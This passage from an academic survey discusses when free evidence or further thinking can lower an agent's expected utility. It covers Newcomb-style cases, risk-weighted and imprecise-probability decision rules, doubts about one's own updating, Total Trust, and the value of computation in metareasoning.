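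Before Schwarz raised these cases, Skyrms had conceded that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory and tried to show that it holds for causal decision theory. He took a state to be a full description of the relevant facts outside the agent's control, so that a state and an act together fix the chance of each consequence. He also assumed that, for a given act and state, the observation changes neither that chance nor the value of the consequence. Under those conditions, he argued, learning can't lower causal expected utility.

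Rain seems to meet both conditions. Once we know what is in the boxes and which one the agent takes, the weather makes no difference to what she gets or how good it is. Schwarz finds Skyrms's argument imprecise and suspects a fallacy. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz offers an explanation that preserves much of Skyrms's result. Looking out of the window in Rain is symptomatic, meaning that it is evidence for a state it does nothing to cause. Causal decision theorists may have to refuse free evidence when learning it is symptomatic, but Skyrms's result holds in other cases.

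Another of Schwarz's cases needs a different explanation. A psychologist has correctly predicted which of two boxes an agent would take if she had no evidence in favour of either, and has put $1 in that box. A friend who has seen the boxes offers her a note saying which one holds the money, and she is 90 per cent confident that it is correct. If she reads the note, she will follow it, and her expected payoff is $0.90. If she doesn't read it, she will get $1, because whichever box she picks will be the one the psychologist predicted.

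Reading the note isn't a symptom of what is in the boxes, and in a sense the theorem's inequality still holds. Before she picks, each box has an expected payoff of $0.50, which is less than $0.90. But the first line of the proof, that choosing now is worth as much as the best available act, is false here because choosing now is worth $1.

The agent in Rain has a difficulty because she will choose using credences she doesn't have yet. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, argued that under causal decision theory, making a free observation is never worse than declining it if the agent can control her future choices. In Rain, such an agent could look out of the window and take the white box anyway. That plan is worth $1, the same as not looking.

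Dziurosz-Serafinowicz would rather amend the theory to forbid any act that seems worse than an alternative when the agent supposes she has chosen it. If she supposes that she looks, she expects to find $1 in the black box. Looking leads her to take that box, so the rule permits looking. It also permits not looking, for the corresponding reason. A known drawback is that in some decision problems the rule permits none of the available acts.

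### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that "look before you leap" is the wrong advice even when looking is free. They would instead tell an agent to make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can freely do so. Looking is one way to do this, but someone betting on a coin could also program a computer to bet on heads if the coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, and never find out which metal it was.

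The proof is even simpler than the theorem's. Suppose she can bet on heads or tails, and the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. She has four patterns to choose from: heads in any weather, tails in any weather, heads only if it rains, and tails only if it rains. The first two are her original options, so the best of the four can't be worse than the best of those two. The argument requires only that her preferences form a consistent ranking, not that she maximise expected utility.

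Ahmed and Salow think that she should look first only when looking is a way of getting the best pattern. What she learns then has to be the complete answer to some question, which rules out overlapping evidence like the dial's. She also has to act on what she learns as she would have chosen in advance. They devised the principle for overlapping evidence and risk-averse agents, but we can try it on the other cases too.

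This works for the crime novel. The reader could pick a rule beforehand, and a friend who knows the plot could follow it to hand her one of the two books. The rule "the novel, whoever did it" keeps the suspense. The rule "the novel, unless it was the butler" would reveal something about the culprit, but she doesn't have to pick it.

In Newcomb Revelation, an evidential decision theorist could leave instructions with a machine that can see into the opaque box. If the predictor is as good at foreseeing her instructions as her choices, the instruction "take one box, whatever is inside" is worth $900,000, the same as refusing to look. She does badly by looking because she would then take both boxes whatever she saw, a policy she rejects now. In Rain, the rule "white, whatever the weather" is worth $1, provided that she doesn't learn what the predictor expected by using the rule.

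The car dealer's case shows why the word "freely" matters. Suppose he has a machine that picks the trick that will work but doesn't tell him which one it is. He stays ignorant, but a customer who knows about the machine will play safe, and he will get 1 instead of 2. She trusted him before because he couldn't match his trick to the facts, and with the machine he can. So he can't use the machine freely, even if it costs nothing to run. The farmers, by contrast, gain because both can see that each man's payment depends on whose crop fails. They sign their agreement before either knows whose crop that will be.

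The psychologist's boxes are a harder test. Taking the box that the note names is worth $0.90, and each pattern that ignores the note seems to be worth $0.50. An agent who ranks the patterns this way will follow the note, although she would have got $1 by just picking a box, so she does worse with the larger menu. Ahmed and Salow's argument assumes that a menu is worth as much as its best option, which isn't true when somebody has already rewarded the choice she would have made from the smaller menu.

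## Risk aversion, imprecise probabilities and doubts about one's own updating

In the examples of the crime novel, the farmers and the car dealer, learning changes what somebody can get. Free information can also harm an agent when it leaves her options unchanged. This can happen if she weighs risks in a way that expected utility theory doesn't allow, lacks precise credences, or doubts that she will draw the right conclusion from what she learns.

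### A gambler who won't look at the first coin

Hirshleifer's farmers disliked risk because an extra sack of corn mattered less to them the more they had. Expected utility theory can easily represent this attitude, which concerns how good each outcome is for them. Lara Buchak argues in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may also give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, however good or bad they are. As Ahmed explains in the review *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, her theory adds a risk function to the usual probabilities and utilities.

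We can work out the expected utility of a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the same sum, except that she puts each chance through a function r first:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The u's are the possible utilities, ordered from worst to best, and each p is the chance of getting at least the corresponding u. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a chance of one half counts as only a quarter, so uncertain improvements count for less than they do in expected utility.

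Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² can take a sure 23 units of utility or gamble on two tosses of a fair coin. The gamble pays 96 for two heads, nothing for heads and then tails, and 32 if the first toss lands tails. Its expected utility is 40, but its risk-weighted expected utility is

0 + (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 18 + 4 = 22,

so she takes the sure 23.

Now suppose she may see the first toss before choosing. If it lands heads, the gamble gives her an even chance of 96 or nothing, which is worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24 to her. If it lands tails, the gamble is worth a certain 32. She will therefore gamble whichever way the coin lands. But by her present standard, doing so is worth only 22, so she refuses to look, and would give up as much as one unit to avoid seeing the coin.

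The theorem's proof requires each act's present value to equal the average of its values after learning. The average of 24 and 32 is 28, but the gamble is worth only 22 to her now. She also violates Savage's principle about the businessman and the election, because she would gamble after learning heads and after learning tails, but won't gamble without knowing which.

She isn't averse to all information, though. If she could see both tosses, she would gladly look.

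| What she does | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | First toss tails | Risk-weighted value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure amount without looking | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Sees the first toss, then takes what she then prefers | 96 | 0 | 32 | 22 |
| Sees both tosses, then takes what she then prefers | 96 | 23 | 32 | about 32.1 |
| Sees the first toss and gambles only after tails | 23 | 23 | 32 | 25.25 |

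The last row is a plan she would like to follow now but would abandon on seeing heads, because she would then slightly prefer the gamble to the sure amount.

### Why the trouble is general

Other risk-averse rules have the same difficulty, so it isn't specific to squaring. Pettigrew derives the difficulty from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets, and its number determines what she wins.

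| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Option B | £1m | nothing | £5m |
| Option C | nothing | £1m | £1m |
| Option D | nothing | nothing | £5m |

Allais claimed that many people prefer A to B and D to C, and that both preferences are rational. A gives a guaranteed fortune, which people don't want to risk. C doesn't guarantee anything, so they might as well try for the £5m with D.

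Suppose an agent with these preferences can first find out whether her ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, she faces the same decision whether she is choosing between A and B or between C and D: a sure £1m or ten chances in eleven of £5m. If she would then take the sure £1m, finding out before choosing between C and D would lead her to choose C, although she now prefers D. If she would take the gamble, finding out before choosing between A and B would lead her to choose B, although she now prefers A. So she will refuse to find out in at least one of the two choices.

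According to Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Peter Wakker gave the general reason in 1988. Under expected utility theory's independence axiom, a preference between two acts can't depend on what happens in the cases where they have the same result. An agent who violates this axiom may prefer one act overall but prefer the other once she knows that those cases haven't arisen.

### An urn with an unknown mixture

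Some agents have no single credence to put into either formula. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the agent doesn't know. She may think only that the probability of drawing a black ball is between 0 and 2/3. Decision theorists represent her beliefs by a set of credence functions, one for each mixture she considers possible, and call her probabilities imprecise.

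She needs a rule for choosing with such a set. One cautious rule, Γ-maximin, is to pick the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Suppose she can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", for a prize worth 90 units to her. The bet on black or yellow has an expected utility of 60 whatever the mixture. The bet on red or yellow could have an expected utility as low as 30, if the urn contains no yellow balls, so under Γ-maximin she bets on black or yellow.

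Now suppose she can first find out whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the bet on red or yellow wins only if the ball is red, and the bet on black or yellow wins only if it is black. At least a third of the balls that aren't yellow are red, but perhaps none is black, so she would switch to the bet on red or yellow. Finding out would therefore leave her with a bet that may be worth only 30 instead of one worth 60, and if she follows her rule, she will refuse to find out.

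Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't extend to imprecise probabilities under the plausible rules that decision theorists have proposed. They also stress that much depends on how the agent handles a sequence of choices. The urn calculation assumed that she predicts what she will choose after finding out, and treats that choice as fixed when deciding whether to find out. If she could commit now to betting on black or yellow whatever she learned, finding out would do her no harm.

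Bradley and Steele prefer a theory that permits an agent to avoid free evidence over one that requires her to avoid it. In the urn case, Γ-maximin requires her to refuse the evidence. A looser rule would permit any option that is best for at least one possible mixture. The bet on red or yellow is best if the urn holds few black balls, and the bet on black or yellow is best if it holds many, so an agent following this rule could either accept the evidence or refuse it.

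### Whether a refusal counts against the rule

Critics have treated these refusals as a reason to reject the rules that lead to them. Neth reports that Wakker thought they showed that breaking the independence axiom is irrational. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein similarly objected that theories that accommodate Ellsberg's urn excuse an aversion to information "which most economists would consider absurd or irrational". Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld went further in 2008. They wrote that if a theory must never let anyone pay to avoid free data, the only suitable one they knew was Bayesian decision theory with a single prior of a standard kind.

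Buchak had defended such refusals in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). She argued that it can be irrational to look for more evidence before deciding when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the gains from other evidence. In the coin case, a first toss of heads is misleading if the second will be tails, because it would lead the agent to take a gamble that pays nothing when she could have had 23. An expected utility maximiser also accepts that true evidence can mislead, but she weights that possibility only by its probability. If an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes, it would be odd to forbid her to give extra weight to being misled.

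That seems a fair reply to anyone who just finds the refusal absurd, but it is weaker against the complaint that the agent is inconsistent over time. After seeing heads, she has the same utilities and the same attitude to risk as before, and she knows more. Yet before looking, she is willing to pay to stop her later self from choosing. According to Neth, Buchak herself counts the negative value of information as a serious drawback of her theory.

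An agent who can stick to a plan avoids this loss. If she looks at the first toss and gambles only after tails, she does 2.25 better than the sure 23 by her present standard. Ye shows more generally that if an agent is certain she will follow whichever plan now seems best, a more informative experiment is never worse for her than a less informative one, because it adds to the plans she can carry out. The argument applies to both imprecise probabilities and risk-weighted utility, and requires only that adding options never makes an unacceptable option acceptable.

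Ye calls this agent "resolute" and contrasts her with the "sophisticated" agent, who foresees her own later preferences and plans around them. Philosophers disagree about which of them is rational. After heads, the resolute agent takes 23 although she now values the gamble at 24. Critics such as Patrick Maher think nobody should choose against her present preferences, while defenders such as David Gauthier think a rational person settles on the best plan for her whole life and keeps to it. Ye suggests that the answer may depend on whether we regard an agent as a series of momentary selves with separate interests or as one person who lasts through time. The agent could avoid the question by asking a friend to place the bet for her if the first toss lands tails, the kind of arrangement Ahmed and Salow recommend.

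Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow (2019) argue that, if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, the problem extends beyond practical choices. On their view, avoiding evidence can then sometimes be commendable even when we consider only how accurate the agent's beliefs will be.

### Doubting one's own response

All these criticisms assume that expected utility theory itself never recommends refusing free information. Neth argues that it sometimes does, if the agent isn't certain she will conditionalize. Neth's examples use coins, but we can adapt the race between horses A and B with new figures.

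The weather forecast was worth 1/4 to the bettor because she expected to back the horse that it favoured. Suppose she now thinks there is a chance e that she will mix the horses up after hearing the forecast and back the wrong one. The right bet is worth 1/4 and the wrong one −5/4, so listening is worth

(1 − e) × 1/4 − e × 5/4 = 1/4 − 1.5e.

Staying out of the betting is worth nothing, so listening harms her by her own reckoning once e exceeds 1/6.

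How much an agent can doubt her own updating and still benefit from new information depends on how much she would lose by making a mistake. Suppose the donor has a chance e of responding to the pilot report in exactly the wrong way, keeping to the established charity after a good result and switching after a bad one. Reading the report is then worth 1.2 − 3.4e to her, so she should read it unless e is above about 0.35.

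If the information is irrelevant, it has no benefit to outweigh the risk of updating badly. In one of Neth's cases, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin she knows is fair, winning $1 or losing $2. She shouldn't bet, whatever the first toss shows. But she thinks there is a chance e that, on seeing heads, she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and become confident that the second toss will land tails. Seeing the first toss is then worth −e/2 to her, so she should refuse to look if she has any doubt at all about how she will update.

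In Neth's other coin case the information is useful, and Ann is afraid of making too much of it. The coin may be biased, so a first toss of heads should raise her credence in a second heads to 2/3. She can make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or a large one that wins $2 or loses $10. With a credence of 2/3, the small bet is worth 1/3 and the large one −2. If she becomes so confident that she makes the large bet, she has made a bad mistake by her present lights. Looking is worth (1 − e)/3 − 2e, which is negative once e exceeds 1/7. (Neth supposes that her credence jumps to 0.9, but at exactly that figure the two bets look equally good to her, so the jump has to be slightly bigger.)

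Neth gives several reasons why a rational agent should have such doubts. She might have a stroke or take a drug that impairs her judgement, and psychologists have found that people often misjudge evidence in predictable ways. An agent who starts with zero credence that she will fail to conditionalize can never raise it by conditionalizing, and it would be strange to be so sure of oneself that no evidence could change one's mind. Even if Ann is sure that she will be rational, she may not be sure that conditionalization is always the rational way to update, and so may doubt that she will conditionalize.

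Neth proves that if an agent has any credence, however small, that she won't conditionalize, there is at least one possible decision in which free information has negative value for her, so the theorem doesn't hold universally. In the horse race, suppose that e is 0.1. Before the forecast, the bettor should expect that if she later gives A a 3/4 chance of winning, A will win only 70 per cent of the time, because she may have mixed up the horses. A bet on A that breaks even at 72 per cent would then look good to her after the forecast, though it looks bad to her beforehand.

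Neth's proof assumes that the agent's departures from conditionalization carry no additional information about which act is best. Under this assumption, doubts about updating can lower the value of information but can't raise it. An agent who departed from conditionalization because she could foresee the second toss would violate the assumption, and she would gain by departing.

Still, the result doesn't show that someone with a small doubt should usually avoid learning. The bet at 72 per cent is harmful only because it falls in the narrow range between the chance of winning that the bettor now expects and the chance she will later think A has. On the original bets, with the same doubt, the forecast is still worth 0.1 to her. Refusal makes more sense when a mistake is likely and serious, and some of Neth's everyday cases are like this. A patient may refuse a blood test because a harmless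 change in the result would lead her or her doctor to choose pointless treatment. An investor may avoid checking his shares each day for fear of trading on small fluctuations. A teacher may mark essays without looking at the names, so that a student's earlier grade doesn't count for more than it should.

Committing to a plan in advance is often a better remedy than avoiding the evidence. Before the forecast, the bettor could write down "A if rain, B if sun" and give the note to someone who will place the bet. Ye points out that an agent who is certain to follow such a plan can benefit from evidence even if she has no idea what she will believe after receiving it.

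### Overreacting and underreacting

Some mistakes in updating are more harmful than others. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Whitmeyer considers a bet that wins 20 or loses 30. An agent who starts with a credence of 0.5 that she would win should take the bet only if her credence rises above 0.6. Suppose some good news ought to raise it to about 0.56. If she overreacts and raises it to 0.625, she takes the bet at an expected loss of nearly 2.

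An agent who underreacts moves only part of the way from her old credence to the correct one. She may miss a good bet, but in that case she does what she would have done without the news. She never does worse in expectation with some information than with none.

However, she can do worse with more information than with less. Suppose she always moves halfway, and that a rough report should take her credence either to 0, with probability 1/3, or to 0.75, with probability 2/3. In the second case she moves to 0.625 and rightly takes the bet, so the report is worth 5 to her. A finer report would divide the good news into two equally likely kinds, which should take her credence to 0.625 and 0.875. She moves only to about 0.56 and 0.69, so she wrongly turns down the bet in the weaker case, and the finer report is worth only about 4.6 to her.

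Whitmeyer considers updating rules on which an agent's final credence depends only on what the correct credence would have been. He proves that Bayes's rule is the only one in this class for which a more informative experiment, in Blackwell's sense, is never worse and is always better for some decision. He also constructs a rule outside the class that meets this condition.

He judges the agent's choices by the correct credences. If we judged them by the credences she ends up with, getting information would always seem better than not getting it, since she changes her mind only when the new act looks better to her. A bettor who overreacts to news will still be glad she heard it, so her satisfaction is poor evidence that hearing it helped.

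### Answers that don't show what one has learned

The agent with the dial lost because she couldn't tell in which cases she would have received her evidence. An agent who could tell, but doesn't consider it, can go wrong in the same way. Pettigrew describes a man with a handkerchief in his pocket. It is rose, teal or ochre, and as far as the agent knows, each colour is equally likely. If she asks about it, he will answer "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. She can then bet on teal, winning 3 if the handkerchief is teal and losing 2 if it isn't.

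Before asking, she thinks the bet is worth 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −1/3, so she declines it. After either answer, two colours remain. If she conditionalizes on what he said, she gives teal a chance of one half, thinks the bet is worth 1/2, and takes it. Asking therefore leads her to take the bet whatever the colour is. Before asking, she values taking the bet at −1/3, so she does better not to ask.

Nilanjan Das would call her inquiry biased, because she knows in advance that it will raise her credence in teal from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the answer. This can't happen if the possible answers form a partition and the agent conditionalizes on the one she learns.

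If she knows how the man chooses his answers, she should conditionalize on the fact that he gave this one. He says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so she should decline the bet if she hears that and take it if she hears "rose or teal". Asking is then worth 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Miriam Schoenfield has shown that this way of updating is best in general when the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Pettigrew notes a dispute about whether agents can always use it. The agent here can hear which answer the man gives, but someone glancing at an unmarked clock may be unable to tell exactly what her eyesight has ruled out.

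Overlapping evidence isn't always harmful. Suppose a visitor will telephone the donor if the new programme works and do nothing if it doesn't, but the donor fails to treat silence as evidence. If the telephone rings, she learns that the programme works and switches to it. If it doesn't ring, her credence stays at 0.4 and she gives to the established charity, which is the right choice because the new programme doesn't work. The arrangement is therefore worth as much to her as perfect information.

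The economist John Geanakoplos found conditions in 1989 that cover this case. What the agent learns must be true, and it must imply that she has learned it. For any two things she might learn, either they must exclude each other or one must imply the other. Free evidence that meets these conditions never lowers expected utility for an agent who conditionalizes, whatever her prior credences and whatever decision she faces. The handkerchief example fails the last condition, because "rose or teal" and "teal or ochre" overlap and neither implies the other.

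When evidence doesn't meet the conditions, its value can depend on the decision. Das considers a twelve-hour version of the dial, which an observer can read only to within an hour either way. She could win a million dollars by guessing whether the hand points to an hour from 1 to 6 or from 7 to 12. Looking raises her chance of winning from one half to certainty. If she instead has to guess whether the hour is odd or even, looking lowers her chance from one half to zero, because it always makes her guess wrongly, as it did with the earlier dial.

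Evidence can be worth having even when it is false. Pettigrew imagines four equally likely states and an act that pays 1 in one state, pays 2 in another and loses 1 in the remaining two. The agent always learns something false about which state she is in. If she is in one of the two states where the act pays, she learns that she is in the other, and the same goes for the two states where it loses. She therefore chooses the act exactly when it pays, which raises the expected value of her choice from 1/4 to 3/4.

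### When to trust a later judgement

False evidence helped in that case because it led to judgements that were a good guide to what to do. So perhaps we should look for conditions on the agent's trust in her later judgement instead of on the evidence. Philosophers say that an agent defers to another judgement when she treats it as a better-informed estimate of what she is estimating now.

Skyrms's condition, by which an agent now adopts whatever credences she supposes she will later have, is one way of deferring. It is sufficient for free information to be worth having, but not necessary. The donor waiting for the telephone to ring knows that if it doesn't, she will still give the programme a 0.4 chance of working. But if she now supposes that she will have that credence, she should be certain, on that supposition, that the programme doesn't work. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for her even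 though she doesn't adopt her later credence.

A weaker condition is that her present credences are some weighted average of the ones she might come to have. Pettigrew shows that this is too weak. Someone who thinks rain and sunshine equally likely may know that she will become certain of whichever is false. Her present credence of one half is still the average of the credences she might come to have, but she would be foolish to act on either of them.

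Kevin Dorst and colleagues found the condition that is exactly strong enough, and published it in 2021 under the name Total Trust. Let X be any quantity, such as next May's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, and let t be any number. On the supposition that her later estimate of X will be at least t, her present estimate of X must be at least t as well:

E(X, given that the later estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

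Molinari (2023) states the principle with t = 0, which is equivalent because we can subtract t from X. Dorst and colleagues proved that an agent satisfies Total Trust if and only if, in every decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well by choosing with her later credences as by choosing now.

We can see why the condition is enough by considering a choice between two acts. Let X be the utility of the act she would reject now minus the utility of the act she would choose now. She will change her mind later only if her later estimate of X is at least zero. Total Trust implies that her present estimate of X, conditional on that later estimate being at least zero, is also at least zero. So she can't now expect to do worse by changing her mind in just those cases.

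The agent with the handkerchief violates Total Trust, because she knows that she will later value the bet on teal at 1/2 but values it at −1/3 now. So does Ann, who thinks that if she ever wants to bet on the fair coin, she will be making a mistake. The bettor with a one in ten chance of mixing up the horses also violates it, though she trusts herself enough to listen when she faces the original bets. Total Trust covers every possible decision, so an agent can violate it and still have good reason to learn before the decision she faces.

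The condition doesn't require the later judgement to be the donor's own. If she trusts a charity evaluator's credences in this way, she should be glad to let them guide her gift. Molinari lists as an open question how to extend Total Trust to imprecise probabilities without ignoring some of the differences between sets of credences.

The gambler with the coins shows that an agent can trust her later beliefs without trusting the choices she will base on them. She knows that she will conditionalize, and she accepts everything she will later believe about the second toss, but she refuses to look because she objects to what she will do with those beliefs. The donor could be in the same position with the evaluator. Even if she trusts his credences completely, she has no reason to let him choose for her if he would choose by his own utilities and cares more about fish than about children's health.

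## When it pays to examine one's own reasoning

The donor may benefit more from correcting her division than from reading the pilot report. But the correction has no value to her on the standard theory, which assumes she is already certain of everything that follows from what she knows.

Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, begins with Savage's 1967 complaint about it. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

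One remedy, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed, is to let the agent treat some logically impossible states as possible. In an example of Lipman's, she can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a 500-digit number printed in front of her is not prime and nothing if it is. Suppose her credence that it isn't prime is 0.6, so the bet is worth $120 to her. If she first finds out whether the number is prime, she will get $200 with probability 0.6 and $100 with probability 0.4, which is worth $160. Finding out is therefore worth $40 before costs. One of the two states contradicts arithmetic, but she can still use both in her calculation.

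In this model, thinking is a kind of observation, so the proof of the theorem works as before, and thinking that takes no time or other resources can't lower expected utility. However, this assumes that the agent already has sensible credences about the outcome of her reasoning and will respond correctly to it. As *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out, calculating such probabilities may itself take substantial resources.

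### A safe, a prime number and a conversation

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) imagine a safe that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. The safe's combination is 40 binary digits, and an agent gets $1,000,000 if she learns the secret number. Suppose she can buy the first 20 digits of the combination. Knowing them would give her no information about the secret number, so a calculation based only on her credences about that number values them at zero.

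But suppose she has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. There are 2⁴⁰ in total, so her chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, and trying is worth about 95 cents. If she knows the first 20 digits, only 2²⁰ combinations remain, so she is sure to open it. The digits are therefore worth almost the whole million dollars. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, compare the digits to a book on speed-reading or a faster search algorithm, which people also buy because it makes a task feasible.

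The safe isn't a pure case of reasoning, because the combination is a fact about the world that she couldn't work out by thinking. An ordinary calculation would also value the digits correctly if it included "try these million combinations" among her acts. Halpern and Pass give a purer example, in which an agent must say whether a number is prime. She wins $1,000 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 if she passes. If she thinks both answers equally likely, a guess is worth nothing on average, so she passes, and a reliable, free test would be worth $999 to her. But if the number is picked at random from those below 2⁴⁰, only about one in 27 is prime, so she can answer "not prime" without thinking and expect to win about $925. The test is then worth only about $75.

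A model of her choice of method needs to include her uncertainty about which programs are correct and how long they take. For any number, either a program that always prints "prime" or one that always prints "not prime" will give the right answer, and both are very fast. Without her uncertainty, the best choice in the model would be whichever of these two is correct, but she has no way of identifying it.

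Halpern and Pass also define the value of a conversation. This is the expected utility of the best way of talking to an informant and then acting, minus that of the best way of acting alone. Suppose an agent will get 100 if she guesses a number between 1 and 100. Alone, she has one chance in a hundred, worth 1. If someone will answer seven yes-or-no questions, she can halve the range with each question until she knows the number, so the conversation is worth 99. (Seven questions fixed in advance, one about each binary digit of the number, would do just as well, but in most conversations a good question depends on the last answer.)

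Now suppose the informant will tell her the number only after she finds the two prime factors of another, enormous number. If computation took no time or effort, this conversation would also be worth 99. But factoring such a number is probably so hard that she would do better not to try, and the conversation is then worth little or nothing.

On this definition, a colleague can help the donor without telling her any new fact. If he asks how many of the enrolled children attended, he directs her to a figure in her own notes and a calculation she could have done herself.

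### What a thought is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of how to choose what to think about in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of a computation. In the simplest case, in which the agent will think once and then act, the definition is:

Value of a computation = expected utility of the act chosen after thinking − expected utility of the best act now − cost of thinking

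The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) also accounts for any later thinking that would be worthwhile. The agent should act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

Suppose act A is worth 10 to an agent. She estimates that act B is worth 8, but if she thought about it, she would find that it was worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability. If she doesn't think, she chooses A and gets 10. If she does, she chooses B when it turns out to be worth 14 and A otherwise, which averages 12. Thinking therefore gains her 2 on average, and she should do it if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that to her.

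| What thinking would show about B | Value of choosing after thinking | Gain before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 11 or 5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 or 7 | 10 | 0 |

Her present estimate of B is 8 in every row, so she can't decide from the estimate alone whether to think. In the last row she is still uncertain about B, but nothing she could discover would make her choose it.

She may also reach the wrong conclusion, like the bettor who might mix up the horses. If she has a chance e of concluding the opposite of the truth about B, choosing after thinking is worth 12 − 6e. Thinking still helps if e is less than a third and the thinking takes little enough effort.

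Which option an agent should think about can depend on the value of another option, even if she already knows that value. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) give an example in which one act is worth either 1.5 or −1.5 and a second is worth either 1.75 or 0.25, with equal chances in each case. A third act has a known value. If that value is 0, the agent would currently choose the second act, which is worth 1 on average. Thinking about the first act gains her 0.25 on average, because she would switch to it if it turned out to be worth 1.5. Thinking about the second gains nothing, because she would choose it even if it were worth only 0.25. But if the third act is worth 1, she would switch to it on learning that the second is worth only 0.25. Thinking about the second act then gains 0.375 on average, while thinking about the first still gains 0.25.

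Hay and colleagues warn against treating thought experiments like real ones. A gambler who tries out an unpromising slot machine loses money while he learns about it. Imagining a bad act usually takes no more effort than imagining a good one, so an agent can give more thought to options that look poor but might not be.

They also prove a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. An optimal thinker's average number of steps can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the case of A and B, perfect information is worth 2, so if each step costs 0.1, she should take no more than 20 steps on average.

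On a particular occasion, though, she may rightly take many more. Suppose one act succeeds half the time and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. She can simulate the second act as often as she likes, with a little effort each time. A failure cancels out a success, so whenever she has seen equal numbers of each, she has as much reason to continue as she had at first. She may end up putting more effort into the decision than it was worth, because the effort she has already made is gone whatever she does next.

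In other problems, there is a fixed limit on how many simulations she should run. For example, if she initially considers every success rate for the second act equally likely, and each simulation costs one hundredth of the prize, she should never run more than 22.

### Deciding how long to think

To use the formula, an agent has to estimate what thinking would show, and that estimate also takes thought. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. I. J. Good instead widened the idea of rationality. According to Hay and colleagues, he used "Type II rationality" for agents that find the best way to think before they act. But an agent that struggles to find the best act will presumably also struggle to find the best amount of thinking.

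Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with someone who is deciding how much to save for retirement. At first his options are amounts to save. But he could work out the amount in several ways, so his options also include these methods. He could also think about which method to use, which adds ways of choosing a method, and there is no obvious place to stop.

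Lipman asks whether such a list is ever complete. We begin with the agent's possible acts and add every way she could reduce her uncertainty about them. She will be uncertain about these additions too. For instance, she may not know whether her calculator can handle the sum. So we add the ways of reducing that uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms, and repeat. Lipman proves that this process eventually reaches a fixed point, where another round adds nothing, although getting there may take more rounds than there are whole numbers. The model then includes everything the agent could do and how good each option seems to her, and she chooses the one that seems best.

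The economist constructs this sequence, and the agent doesn't have to think through any of it. Lipman therefore has a good answer to the charge that it is inconsistent to assume people with limited reasoning choose the best procedure. They choose the one they perceive as best, and he allows that their perceptions may be wildly wrong. For the same reason, his proof is little help to someone deciding whether to keep thinking. Thorstad objects that each round makes the problem less like one people actually face, since the effort needed to solve it rises quickly and the benefits soon diminish.

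If the benefits do diminish, the regress may not matter much in practice. Suppose that thinking about B brings the agent a gain of 2 and a loss of either 1 or 2.5, with equal probability, and she doesn't know which loss it will be. If she habitually thinks about such choices, she gains 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 on average. If she could find out the loss first, she would think only when it was 1, and would gain 0.5 on average. So thinking about B is worth up to 2 before subtracting the loss, but working out whether to think about it is worth only 0.25. She can follow her habit without proving that it is the best one, because she can't lose much by doing so. But the stakes don't have to shrink at every level. A surgeon deciding whether to stop and think during an operation may have as much at stake as in the decision itself.

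Programs that plan have the same problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes optimal metareasoning (the best possible reasoning about what to compute) as intractable, but finds that some metareasoning can be better than none or all of it. A common shortcut is to assume that at most one more step of thought is possible. An agent using this rule often stops too early, as it would have done with the donor's two references. But Hay and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of error the rule produces, so whenever an agent using it would keep thinking, more thought is optimal. Stopping is optimal if the agent would stop now and would still stop whatever further thought showed.

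People often use a cruder rule called satisficing, in which they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. In Thorstad's example, a traveller wants a three-star hotel with breakfast, for less than $150 and within five miles of her conference. The rule saves her a lot of time, but it may also lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one at nearly $150. On reflection she would probably want to change that booking, although it was sensible to search as she did. Thorstad would assess her method and her choice separately, so a good method doesn't automatically justify every choice it produces.

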